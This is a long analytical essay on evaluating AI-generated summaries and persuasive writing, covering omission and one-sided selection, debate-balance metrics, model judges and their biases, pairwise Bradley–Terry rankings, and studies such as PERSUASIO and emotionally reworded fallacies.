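A summary can get a perfect score and still mislead readers. Suppose the council's aide collects results from ten towns that lowered their speed limits. Injury crashes fell in six towns but not in the other four. A model writes a summary that correctly describes five of the six successes and mentions no other town.

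The file supports all five claims, so the supported share is 100%. The summary includes five of the ten findings, so its coverage is 50%. All five are successes, so readers may well conclude that lower limits almost always work, even though they failed in four towns out of ten.

The coverage figure shows that something is missing but not what. A summary with three successes and two failures would also score 100% and 50%, yet give readers the right impression. The difference shows up only when coverage is calculated separately for successes and failures. The first summary covers 5/6 of the successes and none of the four failures, while the second covers half of each. A writer who chose five of the ten towns at random would pick only successes about 2% of the time (6 of the 252 possible selections), so the first summary's selection is itself fairly good evidence of a slant.

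Even this count gives every town equal weight, although one failure in a large city could matter more than several successes in villages. A coverage score means little until someone has decided which findings are important.

For court judgments, lawyers can make that decision. *Adding Argumentation into Human Evaluation of Long Document Abstractive Summarization* (Elaraby, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives guidelines for rating how well a summary covers the arguments in a long legal opinion. Two legal experts rated 90 summaries on a four-point scale, and their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was only 0.46. Instead of using an overall rating, *ARC* reverses the standard procedure by having a model split the important arguments in the *source* into facts. A model judge then marks each fact as present in the summary, missing or misstated.

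*ARC* found that, across eight models and two kinds of document, summaries omitted 28% to 56% of the important facts and misstated 0.2% to 5.7%. These figures exaggerate the gap between omission and error, because a check that starts from the source cannot find claims the summary invented. Summaries of legal opinions also kept the courts' conclusions more reliably than the issues and reasons, so a reader may not be able to judge whether the court decided well.

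The human-written legal summaries covered nearly all the important arguments, but this seems to be partly because the list of those arguments apparently came from the summaries themselves. On scientific articles, where annotators had rated the importance of each sentence separately, human summaries scored 0.84 and the best model 0.80 with the same judge. The gap between models and human writers may therefore be smaller than it appears in the legal results.

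### Invention, distortion, overstatement and selection

A text can depart from its evidence in at least four ways, and the standard procedure catches some of them much better than others.

| Fault | What a summary of the ten towns might do | Does claim-by-claim checking catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Describe a success in an eleventh town | Yes, if the checker has the whole file |
| Distortion | Report a 13% fall as 30% | Yes |
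| Overstated certainty | Turn "the limit may have helped" into "the limit cut crashes" | Only if the checker compares how strongly each is worded |
| One-sided selection | Leave out all four failures | No |

Changing the tense of a sentence can be enough to overstate a finding. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) notes that the past tense ties a result to a particular sample, while the present tense extends it to the present. For example, a summary might turn "crashes fell in six towns" into "lower speed limits reduce crashes". The paper counts a summary as overgeneralised when it contains a general conclusion and the original contains none.

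People and software may judge the same claim differently. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), the model judge GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that one human annotator had accepted. According to the paper, this happened because the judge applied a separate "overstated" criterion more strictly to borderline cases.

*SciZoom* (2026) offers some indirect evidence that AI makes writing less cautious. Words such as "may" and "suggest" became 22.8% less common in the abstracts of machine-learning papers after language models came into wide use. But it compares abstracts from different periods, not summaries with their sources, and human authors' habits may also have changed.

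Whether one-sided selection is a fault depends on what the text claims to be. A lawyer who leaves the other side's best evidence out of a closing speech doesn't deceive the jury, because the jury knows whom the lawyer represents and hears the other lawyer too. If the aide openly asks for the case in favour, it is up to the opponents to bring up the four failures. Requiring every argument to be balanced would make advocacy impossible, and advocates often find evidence that a neutral writer would miss.

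This defence works only if readers know that the text takes a side and also get the other side. Altemeyer and colleagues warn that argument summaries can mislead by filtering out arguments, and they ask people to always disclose when they use such systems. Disclosure meets the first condition but doesn't give readers the other side. A council member who has one AI-written brief and hears no opponent is in a much worse position than a juror, who hears both sides.

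Even an open advocate should mention a fact that undermines the text's own evidence, such as the new crossings, and should not support a general statement by leaving out the cases that contradict it. "Towns that lowered the limit saw fewer crashes" covers all ten towns and is wrong about four of them, so a checker with the full file can treat it as a distortion rather than a selection of favourable cases.

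### Measuring the balance of a debate

Cunningham and colleagues propose five metrics for checking a neutral summary of a debate, each comparing the network of arguments in the summary with the network in the debate. One tests whether a proposal with net support or opposition in the debate still has it in the summary.

In their examples, each speaker's argument starts at a strength of 0.2. Arguments on the same side combine with diminishing returns: strengths *a* and *b* make *a* + *b* − *ab*. If nobody answers them, *n* such arguments therefore have a combined strength of 1 − 0.8ⁿ. The proposal's strength is then:

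strength = 0.5 + 0.5 × (combined support − combined attack)

Treat the ten towns as arguments about the lower limit. In the full file, the six successes combine to 0.738 and the four failures to 0.590, so the proposal has a strength of about 0.57. In the summary with five successes, nothing attacks the proposal and its strength rises to 0.84. The summary with three successes and two failures gives 0.56. The five metrics work out as follows:

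| Metric | What it measures | Five successes | Three successes, two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument relevance | Share of arguments that bear on a proposal | 1 | 1 |
| Pro-con ratio (0.6 in the file) | Share of relevant arguments that favour the proposal | 1 | 0.6 |
| d-preferability-consistency | Share of proposals that keep their status under a strict rule, which accepts a proposal only if there is an answer to every attack | 0 | 1 |
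| Balance-consistency | Share of proposals that stay on the same side of 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| ε-accuracy | Share of proposals whose strength stays within a margin ε, here 0.1 | 0 | 1 |

Three of the metrics detect the misleading summary, but balance-consistency does not, because the file already favours the proposal and the summary only exaggerates how strongly.

Cunningham and colleagues applied the metrics to summaries of two European Parliament debates by two Claude models, Sonnet and the smaller Haiku. Balance-consistency was between 0.19 and 0.53, and ε-accuracy between 0 and 0.52. The summaries left out much of the opposition, so proposals that members had contested looked popular. One proposal, to continue a programme for better regulation, had a strength of 0.47 in the debate but 0.89 in Haiku's summary, which kept three supporting arguments and one opposing argument. The prompt had asked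 for a "comprehensive summary", so models can select arguments one-sidedly without being asked to.

Older automatic scores barely detected the problem. BERTScore, which compares texts by similarity of meaning, was between 0.82 and 0.84 for all four summaries. Another score, which measures how many summary sentences the source supports, was higher for Haiku than for Sonnet in the first debate (0.69 against 0.60), although Haiku preserved the balance less well.

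There are reasons to doubt the exact figures. Haiku also built the networks, and in a separate test it matched the human coders' labels on only 68% of sentence pairs. Some of its links look doubtful. For instance, it counted a general remark about economic growth as support for the regulation programme. The cut-off at 0.5 also produces odd verdicts for evenly contested proposals. Sonnet's summary fails on the regulation proposal because it moves it from 0.47 to 0.54, but passes on another proposal despite moving it from 0.60 to 0.90. Cunningham and colleagues have not yet tested whether readers' judgements of faithfulness match the metrics.

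### Summaries that should take one side

Other researchers deliberately ask models for one-sided summaries. In *Summarization of Opinionated Political Documents with Varied Perspectives*, Deas and McKeown (2024) collected commentary on 907 political issues from The Flip Side, a publication that presents the views of the American left and right side by side. A model has to summarise each side's view separately, so readers get both.

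Ri, Deas and McKeown (2025), in *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization*, define two scores for this task:

coverage = the side's key points in the summary / all of that side's key points

faithfulness = the side's key points in the summary / all key points in the summary

By these definitions, the summary with five successes has a coverage of 5/6, or 83%, and a faithfulness of 100%. Adding the four failures would lower its faithfulness to 5/9, or 56%, even though every added sentence would be true and in the file. This penalty makes sense when a second summary presents the other side's case. But using the same score to train a model that writes stand-alone briefs would teach it to leave out opposing evidence.

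Annotators compared summaries with the original commentary. Those that a small Llama model wrote from an ordinary prompt scored 0.35 for coverage and 0.64 for faithfulness. On average, a summary included 1.3 of its side's key points, omitted 3.1 and added 0.8 that the annotators could not find in the source. Training the model to prefer its own higher-scoring summaries improved both scores, raising coverage to 0.44 and faithfulness to 0.72.

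Key points are a coarse measure, because a summary can include the right point but state it too strongly. So Deas and McKeown had political science students rate whether summaries captured a side's stance, its intensity ("praises" is stronger than "supports"), how much agreement there was within the side, and why it held its view. They also tried to automate some of these ratings, but the automatic scores for stance, intensity and the object of the opinion were no better than guessing, with correlations to the students' ratings between −0.10 and 0.09.

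Altemeyer and colleagues have more success with a simpler task, in which a model makes the same counts as their human annotators. The model's coverage scores correlate with human scores at up to 0.77 across topics and up to 0.80 within a topic and side. For redundancy, the highest correlations are 0.85 and 0.82, respectively. The method needs a good reference list and does not measure faithfulness. It also works on one side of one topic at a time, so a set of points with no opposing arguments can get full marks.

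### Do persuasive rewrites keep to the facts?

These methods check texts whose main purpose is to report what others said. *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* is more relevant to persuasive writing. Its dataset, Persuaficial, contains about 65,000 texts in six languages. Four models produced these by paraphrasing a persuasive passage, making its persuasion subtler, making its persuasion stronger, or writing a new persuasive text from a one-sentence factual summary of the passage.

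For the paper, the two annotators checked 400 English texts. They compared only the newly written texts with the factual sentence, and compared paraphrases and rewrites with the original passage. Both annotators accepted 97.7% of the texts on the two persuasion criteria, but only 88.2% when faithfulness was also required. So nearly one text in ten followed its instructions persuasively but failed the factual check with at least one annotator. The paper describes most of these failures as minor deviations.

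The one-in-ten figure probably understates how often the texts contain invented material. The new English texts averaged 60 words and started from a single sentence, so much of their material had to come from elsewhere. Under the guidelines, annotators were to reject a text only for "factual distortion", so harmless-looking additions could pass. The factual sentences were also imperfect. Annotators accepted only 91.2% of a separate sample of 200, so a text could match its sentence and still misreport the source passage.

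Many of the original passages were also propaganda or other slanted writing, so a faithful rewrite may repeat false claims. The 88.2% figure combines all four ways of writing, so it cannot show whether asking for stronger persuasion made the texts less faithful. Comparing separate figures for the strengthened texts and the plain paraphrases would test this directly, because both started from the same passages.

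### How well automatic checks agree with people

Checking by hand is too expensive for most projects, so model judges now do much of the checking. They do best when given the claim and the evidence together. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a model judge decided whether quotations fully supported, partly supported or did not support 70 medical claims. On this narrow task, the model agreed with two human annotators (kappa 0.86 and 0.81) about as closely as they agreed with each other (0.85).

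Results on other tasks depend heavily on the judge. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) tuned a judging prompt on 540 human-labelled texts and tested it on 108 new ones. Agreement with the human labels, measured by weighted kappa, stayed at 0.71 with Kimi but fell from 0.56 to 0.35 with DeepSeek, the model used to tune the prompt. *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026) had two biotechnology students and two model judges assess 100 AI answers about biomedical claims, including many difficult ones. Agreement among the four was low on every question, and one model hardly agreed with either student on the verdicts.

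A model judge that usually agrees with people can also be wrong about most of the claims it flags, if few claims are bad. In the search audit, model judges agreed with people on 80% to 95% of claims, but the samples contained equal numbers of claims that one of the judges had passed and failed. Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time about both good and bad claims, and 50 claims in 1,000 are bad. It flags 45 of the bad claims and 95 good ones, so only about a third of the 140 flagged claims are bad. Such a judge is useful for choosing which claims a person should check, but not for certifying a text.

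The human labels are also flawed. Under most benchmarks' rules, one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful, but people give a single verdict on the whole summary. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) compared such verdicts with sentence-by-sentence judgements from five models, whose error rates ranged from about 10% to 29%. On two of four benchmarks, the human verdicts followed the average sentence score more closely than the strict rule for all five models. On the other two, this held for three of the five. A reviewer then checked 78 sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries people had called faithful, and confirmed 61 as errors. A model judge can therefore score high on agreement with people by being as lenient as they are.

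An automatic measure that works on one kind of text may not work on another. Dai, Karimi and Fang (2024), in *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics*, found that researchers had tested most automatic measures on news. They cite a study in which two types of measure had correlations of 0.45 to 0.59 with human judgements of news summaries, but −0.03 to 0.11 for biomedical ones. It is also difficult to measure how well a summary covers legal arguments. *ARC*'s scores had a correlation of 0.59 with the experts' ratings, compared with 0.54 for a simple count of shared words. With only 87 summaries, that difference could be due to chance.

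Omissions are the hardest fault for software to find, because a missing fact leaves no sentence to inspect. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, change one fact in the source and measure how much this lowers the probability a language model assigns to the same summary. The probability should drop if the summary states the fact. They tested the method on 80 pairs of summaries that differed in whether they included a particular fact. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, it scored 0.76 to 0.83, compared with 0.64 for the best method that used only the texts. But rewording a fact without changing its meaning also affects the probability, and correcting for this lowered the scores to between 0.59 and 0.62. Someone also has to specify which fact to look for.

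*OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) describes software trained to identify which facts matter, using hospital summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were common. In 25 AI-written summaries of hospital stays, the software found an average of 5.6 omissions per summary that at least one of two clinicians confirmed as medically meaningful. A similar tool for political arguments would need a large stock of summaries that people on both sides accept as fair. The Flip Side's summaries are a possible start, but at about one sentence per side they are too short to show which evidence a longer brief should include.

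## Comparing texts in pairs, and persuasion with sound reasoning

Persuasiveness ratings often fail to separate a convincing text from a slightly more convincing one, as in ASE, where the average ratings were very close together. Many researchers therefore show people two texts and ask which is more convincing. Like ratings, these comparisons measure how persuasive a text seems, which is only weakly linked to whether it changes minds.

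### Why choosing is easier than scoring

*Which argument is more convincing?* (Habernal and Gurevych, 2016) illustrates why it helps to compare arguments in pairs, using two comments from an online debate about compulsory physical education. The first, full of spelling mistakes, blames 112,000 deaths in a year on lack of exercise. The second says that some children, especially rich ones, don't understand anything else. Whether the first comment deserves a 2 or a 3 out of 5 depends on the reader's standards, but most people can see that it is more convincing than the second. Both comments take the same side, so a reader's own view of physical education favours neither.

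The researchers told their workers not to judge whether the arguments were true, so the workers' choices do not measure accuracy. One worker preferred the first comment because it "uses statistics", and the statistic counted in its favour whether or not it was correct.

*Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (Toledo, Gretz and colleagues, 2019) tried both scoring arguments singly and comparing them in pairs, using a collection of about 6,300 short arguments. For single arguments, people said whether they would recommend each one to a friend preparing a speech, and its score was the share who said yes. For pairs, people said which of the two arguments most people would prefer.

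| | Single arguments | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between annotators (kappa) | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Correlation between two separate sets of labels | 0.53 | 0.81 |

This comparison flatters the pairs. Toledo and colleagues chose pairs whose scores already differed by at least 0.2, and repeated the labelling only for pairs on which at least 70% of people had agreed. They also had about 16 people label each pair in the original round, whereas each set of single scores in the repeat test came from as few as seven. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates how much a correlation *r* would rise with *k* times as many raters:

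new correlation = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

With *k* = 16/7 and *r* = 0.53, the result is about 0.72, so the extra raters could account for about two-thirds of the gap between 0.53 and 0.81.

Studies in other fields also favour comparisons over ratings. *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (2017) found that comparing words by how positive or negative they are could be as reliable as rating them, with 30% as many annotations. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) reports higher agreement when image captions are compared than when they are rated. For paintings, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) found that comparisons helped most with overall quality, and suggests that this is because vaguer criteria are harder to score. Convincingness is about as vague as overall quality, so comparisons may help with it too.

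Annotators comparing two texts still disagree when the texts are close in quality, though. ASE's annotators barely agreed on which of two pieces of evidence to use. Comparing every pair is also more work, since *n* texts make *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, or 45 for ten texts and 4,950 for a hundred. And choosing the better of two texts doesn't show whether either one is good.

A ranking also requires mostly consistent choices. If people prefer A to B and B to C, they should prefer A to C. Toledo and colleagues found this consistency in 96.2% of 892 triplets, compared with 75% expected from random choices. Preselecting the pairs helped raise this figure too.

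### From choices to strengths

The Bradley–Terry model turns such choices into strengths. Most papers write it with θ, the natural logarithm of the strength *s*:

p(i beats j) = exp(θi) / (exp(θi) + exp(θj))

Only the difference between the two texts' θs matters. If the θs are equal, each text has a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 gives the text with the higher θ a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%.

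Suppose the council's aide adds a third summary, C, and 30 readers compare each pair. They prefer A to B, B to C, and A to C, each by 22 to 8.

| Summary | Wins | Strength *s* | θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44 | 4 | 1.39 |
| B | 30 | 2 | 0.69 |
| C | 16 | 1 | 0 |

The right strengths make each summary's expected wins equal its actual wins. A's expected wins are 30 × 4/(4 + 2) + 30 × 4/(4 + 1) = 20 + 24 = 44.

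A program can find them by starting every strength at 1 and repeatedly applying this rule:

new strength = wins / sum over rivals of [30 / (own strength + rival's strength)]

In the first round, A gets 44/(15 + 15) = 1.47, B gets 1.00 and C gets 0.53, a ratio of 2.75 to 1.88 to 1. The ratio is 3.50 to 2.04 to 1 after the second round and settles at 4 to 2 to 1 with further rounds.

The model predicts that A beats C by 24 to 6, but the readers' margin was 22 to 8. It overshoots because it gives each summary a single strength, so A's lead over C in strength must be the sum of A's lead over B and B's lead over C. Real preferences can break this rule. If readers had preferred C to A by 22 to 8, each summary would have 30 wins and the same strength. The model would then predict an even split for every pair, although readers had a clear favourite in each.

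When researchers rank authors instead of texts, the model gives each author a single strength that applies across all topics and opponents. Someone who argues well about health and badly about tax gets an average of the two, weighted by how often each topic came up.

### Persuasive reasons for a choice

*Persuasiveness of Generated Free-Text Rationales in Subjective Decisions* (Elaraby, Litman and colleagues, 2024) used pairs to compare how well models justify a choice. Each of nine models, all now long out of date, had to pick the better of two arguments for the same side of a question and explain why.

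Of the 400 argument pairs, the researchers kept only the 30 for which all nine models picked the argument people had preferred, so every explanation in a comparison defended the same choice. Two models mostly wrote explanations that were incoherent or repeated the argument, so only seven were ranked. Three workers judged each of 204 pairs of explanations, and their agreement had an alpha of 0.56.

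Each explanation then received a score:

score = number of rivals beaten + 0.5 × number of ties

An explanation that beat three rivals, tied with two and lost to one would score 4. Elaraby and colleagues used these scores to rank the explanations for each argument pair, giving higher numbers to more persuasive ones, and then averaged each model's ranks. Llama2-70B-chat, an open model from Meta, averaged 7.00, ahead of GPT-4 at 5.72 and GPT-3.5 at 5.18.

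If 7 is the top rank among seven models, Llama2-70B-chat could average 7.00 only by coming first every time, which would make the standard deviation of its ranks zero, but the paper reports 1.09. The 204 comparisons also cover only about seven of the 21 possible pairings for each argument pair, and the score, unlike the Bradley–Terry model, does not adjust for the strength of a text's rivals. Llama2-70B-chat's first place is somewhat more credible than the figures, because GPT-4 also ranked it first when acting as the judge.

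The strongest factor in persuasiveness was *contrast*, which means explaining what was wrong with the rejected argument. Length came second and new information third. When the researchers compared only explanations of similar length, contrast was still more common among the persuasive ones, but new information was not. Part of that difference may come from the labels, since annotators agreed well on what counted as contrast (alpha 0.82) but poorly on what counted as new (0.31). Llama2-70B-chat and GPT-4 also used contrast more than the other models, so some of its apparent effect may come from those models' other strengths.

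In a small experiment, Elaraby and colleagues told the weaker Llama2-7B-chat to write two sentences for its choice and two against the alternative. Its average rank, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 4.31 to 6.65. The instruction also made the explanations longer, so the contrast with the alternative may not account for all of the improvement.

Criticizing the alternative can be good reasoning, since a fair comparison has to deal with both options, but the criticism can also be unfair. In one printed example, the rejected argument says that self-driving vehicles will be safer and that relatively few people will lose their jobs. The rewritten explanation mentions only "potential job losses" from that argument and lists safety among the strengths of the other one. By the standards for summaries, this distorts the source. Nobody counted how often this happened, although the study had both the sources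 and the persuasiveness scores.

The paper finds no significant correlation between persuasiveness and "accuracy". Accuracy here means how often a model picked the argument that the crowd had preferred, which has little to do with truth. With only seven models, a correlation would also have to exceed about 0.75 to be significant.

### Debates with a formal winner

Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, ask whether sounding persuasive means arguing well. They built PERSUASIO, a platform on which people and models debate under formal rules, and compared two rankings of the same debaters, one based on readers' choices and the other on the outcomes of the debates. The debates are conversations, and nobody checked them against sources.

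The 22 debaters were 13 computer science students from the University of Liverpool and nine model set-ups. These combined three models (GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium, none of them recent) with three ways of running them:

- In the *base* set-up, the model wrote its replies from a single set of instructions.
- In the *multi-agent* set-up, separate prompts wrote candidate sentences for each type of move, and another prompt picked the most persuasive ones.
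- The *retrieval* set-up added political statements from a database to the multi-agent version.

All 192 debates were about the trade-offs of government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare in the UK. One speaker argued from the left and the other from the right, with at most five sentences a turn. The students didn't know whether their opponent was a person or a model.

The rules come from *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue* (Prakken, 2006), a review of such systems. A speaker can make a claim, ask why, give reasons, ask for an opinion, concede a point or retract one. The platform kept a list of each speaker's commitments, the statements they had publicly taken on. A debater lost by conceding the opponent's opening claim or by retracting their own. If neither side had lost after 40 turns, or after 30 minutes if a person took part, the debate was a draw and counted as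 half a win for each side.

For the readers' ranking, 3,234 people in the UK compared four-turn excerpts from different debates and said which of two speakers on the same political side had the more persuasive arguments. Robinson and colleagues drew six pairs of excerpts for each of the 231 pairings of debaters and showed each pair to seven people, which gave 9,702 judgements. They fitted one Bradley–Terry model to these judgements and another to the debate results.

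Two people who read the same excerpts agreed only slightly (alpha 0.19), but the ranking as a whole was stable. Rankings from readers of a single age group, gender or political group agreed with the overall ranking, with alphas of 0.78 to 0.99. These figures are somewhat inflated because the overall ranking includes each group's votes.

All nine model set-ups placed above all 13 students in the readers' ranking, but a student came first in the ranking based on debate results. The paper's text says humans took six of the top ten places in that second ranking, but its table shows five: first, sixth, seventh, ninth and tenth.

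| Set-up | GPT-4o | Grok 3 | Mistral Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3rd with readers, 4th in debates | 9th, 12th | 8th, 2nd |
| Multi-agent | 5th, 11th | 4th, 3rd | 7th, 8th |
| Retrieval | 1st, 13th | 2nd, 14th | 6th, 5th |

The models outranked the students overall on both perceived persuasiveness and debate results, though by a smaller margin in the debates. All nine model set-ups finished in the top 14 on debate results, and eight of the 13 students filled the last eight places. The model ranked higher in 90 of the 117 possible pairings of a model set-up with a student. Robinson and colleagues therefore overstate the contrast when they conclude that models dominate in perceived persuasiveness but "fall sharply" in the logical ranking, while humans show the opposite pattern.

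The agreement between the two rankings has an alpha of 0.41. They put 88 of the 231 pairs of debaters (38%) in opposite orders, whereas two unrelated rankings would reverse about half.

| Pairs of debaters | Reversed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A model and a student | 27 of 117 | 23% |
| Two students | 39 of 78 | 50% |
| Two models | 22 of 36 | 61% |

All the agreement therefore comes from the models' lead over the students. Within either group, the debater whom readers found more persuasive was no more likely to rank higher on results. This fits the earlier worry that comparing strong writers with weak ones could show a link between two qualities that doesn't exist among writers of similar ability.

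### How far to trust the two rankings

Robinson and colleagues describe the study as exploratory and report no significance tests. Spearman's rho between the two rankings, calculated from the published ranks, is 0.40. With 22 debaters, a rough 95% interval runs from just below 0 to about 0.7, so the rankings could be unrelated or could agree fairly well.

The ranking from debate results is much less reliable than the other. Readers judged each debater 882 times, but of the 192 debates, 144 were between two models, 36 between a student and a model, and 12 between two students. Students averaged fewer than five debates each. Even if the opponents' strengths were known exactly, five evenly matched debates would leave an uncertainty of about 1.75 on a student's θ, or nearly a factor of six in strength either way, so the student in first place could easily belong in the middle.

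The paper cites a mathematical result that about 68 comparisons are enough to rank 22 debaters reliably. It had 192 debates, but three-quarters of them had no student in them, so the higher total does not make the students' rankings much more reliable. Mistral Medium never debated a student, so its places relative to the students depend on how both did against other opponents.

These problems also affect the finding about retrieval. Readers ranked all three models higher with retrieval than in the multi-agent version without it. In the ranking by debate results, retrieval moved GPT-4o down two places and Grok 3 down eleven, but moved Mistral up three. Retrieval therefore appears to have made the models sound more persuasive without reliably helping them win. It is unclear whether it made them worse debaters. The multi-agent design without retrieval didn't reliably improve even the readers'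 ranking, where GPT-4o fell from third to fifth.

In this study, "retrieval" meant fetching political statements from 2020 and 2021 that matched the debater's assigned side. The software used them as examples and to build a persona, with entries for values, rhetorical patterns and "emotional triggers". A model with such help might well sound more like a politician without reasoning any better. The result would be disturbing if the models had retrieved studies or statistics, as the council's aide would want, but the study didn't test that.

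The results are also limited to a single topic. Some students said they did not know the difference between left-wing and right-wing positions, which must have made it harder to argue for either. The ranking could have been different with professional debaters or a topic the students knew well.

### Does the logical winner have the sounder argument?

The debate rules do not measure soundness. Prakken explains that a dialogue system defines when a statement is appropriate, rather than when it is true, as logic does. The systems in the review specify which moves are allowed but not how to use them well. A speaker's commitments also need not match his beliefs, as when a defendant publicly maintains his innocence while knowing that he is guilty.

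In Prakken's own example, Paul claims that his car is safe because it has an airbag. Olga replies that newspapers have reported airbags going off without cause, and Paul answers that newspapers are unreliable on technology. Olga then says that the car's top speed is very high, and Paul gives up his claim. Under PERSUASIO's rules Olga wins, although nobody has established that a high top speed makes a car unsafe. Paul could have avoided defeat by asking her why it does.

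A debater who never concedes cannot lose, however bad the argument, so a careful debater who admits a good point may lose to a stubborn one. In PERSUASIO, the models also judged for themselves whether they had conceded or retracted. Robinson and colleagues chose this because people in ordinary debates also decide for themselves when they have lost, but they acknowledge that some models may be more willing to give in. The instructions discouraged giving in by ranking conceding and retracting as the least persuasive moves.

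Classification errors add to the uncertainty. GPT-4o classified the moves in debates with students, and the candidate models had a macro F1 of only 0.60 to 0.62 on a test of 60 sentences. Much of the error came from confusing "why" questions with other questions, a distinction that doesn't decide a debate. Without those two categories, the score was still only about 0.75.

Some formal systems come closer to judging the arguments themselves. Sanjay Modgil of King's College London describes one in which the outcome depends on which arguments are justified after the system weighs the attacks on them. The system also takes into account arguments about which of two conflicting arguments to prefer. A debater could lose under such a system without admitting anything. But the system would still consider only the objections that someone raised, so a false premise could survive if nobody challenged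 it.

PERSUASIO is better understood as a comparison of two kinds of persuasion. It ranks participants both by how well they impressed onlookers and by how well they got an opponent to give in. The two rankings differ, so a system trained on readers' preferences may not get better at winning over someone who argues back. But the study can't establish that persuasive models reason badly. To test that, independent judges would have to assess whether the arguments in the same excerpts support their conclusions, preferably without knowing who wrote them or which ones readers preferred.

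### Emotional wording and missed fallacies

Another way to study persuasion and reasoning is to start with arguments known to be bad. *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (Chen, Greschner and colleagues, 2025) uses 200 short arguments from educational websites about fallacies, which are arguments whose reasons do not properly support their conclusions. The set has 40 of each of five types: hasty generalisations, personal attacks, appeals to popularity, false causes and circular claims.

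Four language models rewrote the arguments to be more emotional while keeping the faulty reasoning. They added a personal story or a vivid image, or swapped in loaded words. For example, the claim that people who don't like K-pop are racist became a claim about people who "hate" it. With four new versions of each original, there were 1,000 arguments in total.

Three people judged each argument. They named the emotion they felt most strongly, chose one of five fallacies or "none", and rated how convincing the argument was from 1 to 5.

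| | Originals | Emotional versions |
|---|---|---|
| Share that people marked as fallacious | about 91% | about 86% |
| Naming the right fallacy (macro F1) | 0.563 | about 0.48 |
| Convincingness, in standard deviations from the average | −0.03 | about 0.01 |

People became worse at identifying fallacies, with a relative drop in F1 of 14.5%, but found the arguments hardly more convincing. Loaded words hurt fallacy identification the most with three of the four models, although they added the least text. Chen and colleagues suggest that a story or an image leaves the original argument intact, while loaded words spread through the argument and make its flaw harder to see.

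The rise in convincingness is about what the missed fallacies alone would produce. When people marked an argument "none", meaning they saw no fallacy, they rated it 0.9 standard deviations above average, and about one standard deviation above arguments in which they saw one. If 5% more arguments pass as free of fallacies, the average rating should rise by about 0.05 standard deviations, and the observed rise was 0.04. So readers seem to care about bad reasoning when they notice it, and emotional wording may persuade partly by making it harder to notice. This evidence is weak because the same person gave both judgements, and someone who already liked an argument may have looked less hard for a flaw.

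The design leaves other explanations open. None of the arguments was sound, so we can't tell whether emotional wording made people worse at separating good arguments from bad or just less willing to call anything a fallacy. There were also no unemotional rewrites for comparison, and any rewriting by a model might obscure the usually obvious flaw in a textbook example. In an earlier test of all eight models under consideration, 11% of rewrites failed to preserve the original reasoning. The researchers then picked better models and dropped the most disruptive technique, but some of the "missed" fallacies may still have changed in the rewriting. The drop from 91% to 86% is also only about two standard errors on a simple count.

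The models were also bad at producing the emotion they aimed for. In that earlier test, the intended emotion differed from the one people identified in 74% of cases, and in the main study people reported no emotion for nearly half of the arguments. Chen and colleagues therefore also compared results by the emotion that people said they felt:

| Emotion felt | Naming the right fallacy (macro F1) |
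|---|---|
| Enjoyment | 0.528 |
| None | 0.437 |
| Sadness | 0.337 |
| Fear | 0.283 |

People rated arguments that made them feel fear, sadness or enjoyment as about 0.3 standard deviations more convincing than unemotional ones. When they felt fear or sadness, they also made more mistakes about the reasoning. When they enjoyed an argument, they were if anything better at naming the fallacy, but still found the argument more convincing. If that pattern holds up, teaching readers to spot fallacies would protect them from some persuasive bad arguments but not from the ones they enjoy. It may not hold up, because the experiment did not assign these feelings at random, and people who missed a fallacy may have been more inclined to take a frightening argument seriously.

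## Language models as judges of persuasiveness

Human judgements take a long time to collect. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) used ratings of 631 debate speeches of about 600 words each. Fifteen people rated each speech, which comes to about 400 hours of reading. A language model can read all the speeches for between 10 cents and $3, at the prices listed for 21 model judges in *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026). Researchers can also use models in tests that would be unethical to run on people, such as attempts to con someone out of money.

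Hu (2026), in *ARGUS*, uses the three common ways to set up a model judge. ARGUS is a program that writes arguments. It models what the audience believes, plans the argument, searches the web for evidence, writes a draft and revises it. Hu had GPT-5.4 compare its arguments with those of four simpler methods:

- *Scoring one text.* The judge gave each argument 0 to 5 points for persuasiveness, coherence and factual accuracy, among other qualities.
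- *Choosing between two.* The judge scored two arguments from 0 to 10, once in each order. A lead of more than half a point counted as a win and anything less as a tie.
- *Simulating a reader.* The judge played a sceptic who held the opposite view and rated from 1 to 10 how far the argument had changed its mind.

The sceptic's rating resembles a persuasive effect, but like the other two scores it is only a prediction about people.

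### Position, length and self-preference

A judge with *position bias* favours a text because of where it appears. To test for this, researchers show the judge each pair of texts in both orders. Norman and colleagues measure how far the share of wins for one position departs from one half. On ordinary chatbot answers, the departure was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small model that chose the text in one position about 69% of the time. Qwen also gave almost identical verdicts when the researchers repeated the test, so consistent verdicts don't show that a judge is unbiased.

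A judge's average bias toward the first or second text can be near zero even if its verdicts often depend on the order, because biases in opposite directions cancel out. Norman and colleagues therefore also count how often swapping the texts reverses the verdict. The median judge reversed 9% of its verdicts on the chatbot answers and 17% on a harder set. Two persuasive texts of similar quality are also hard to compare, so researchers who study persuasion should always test both orders.

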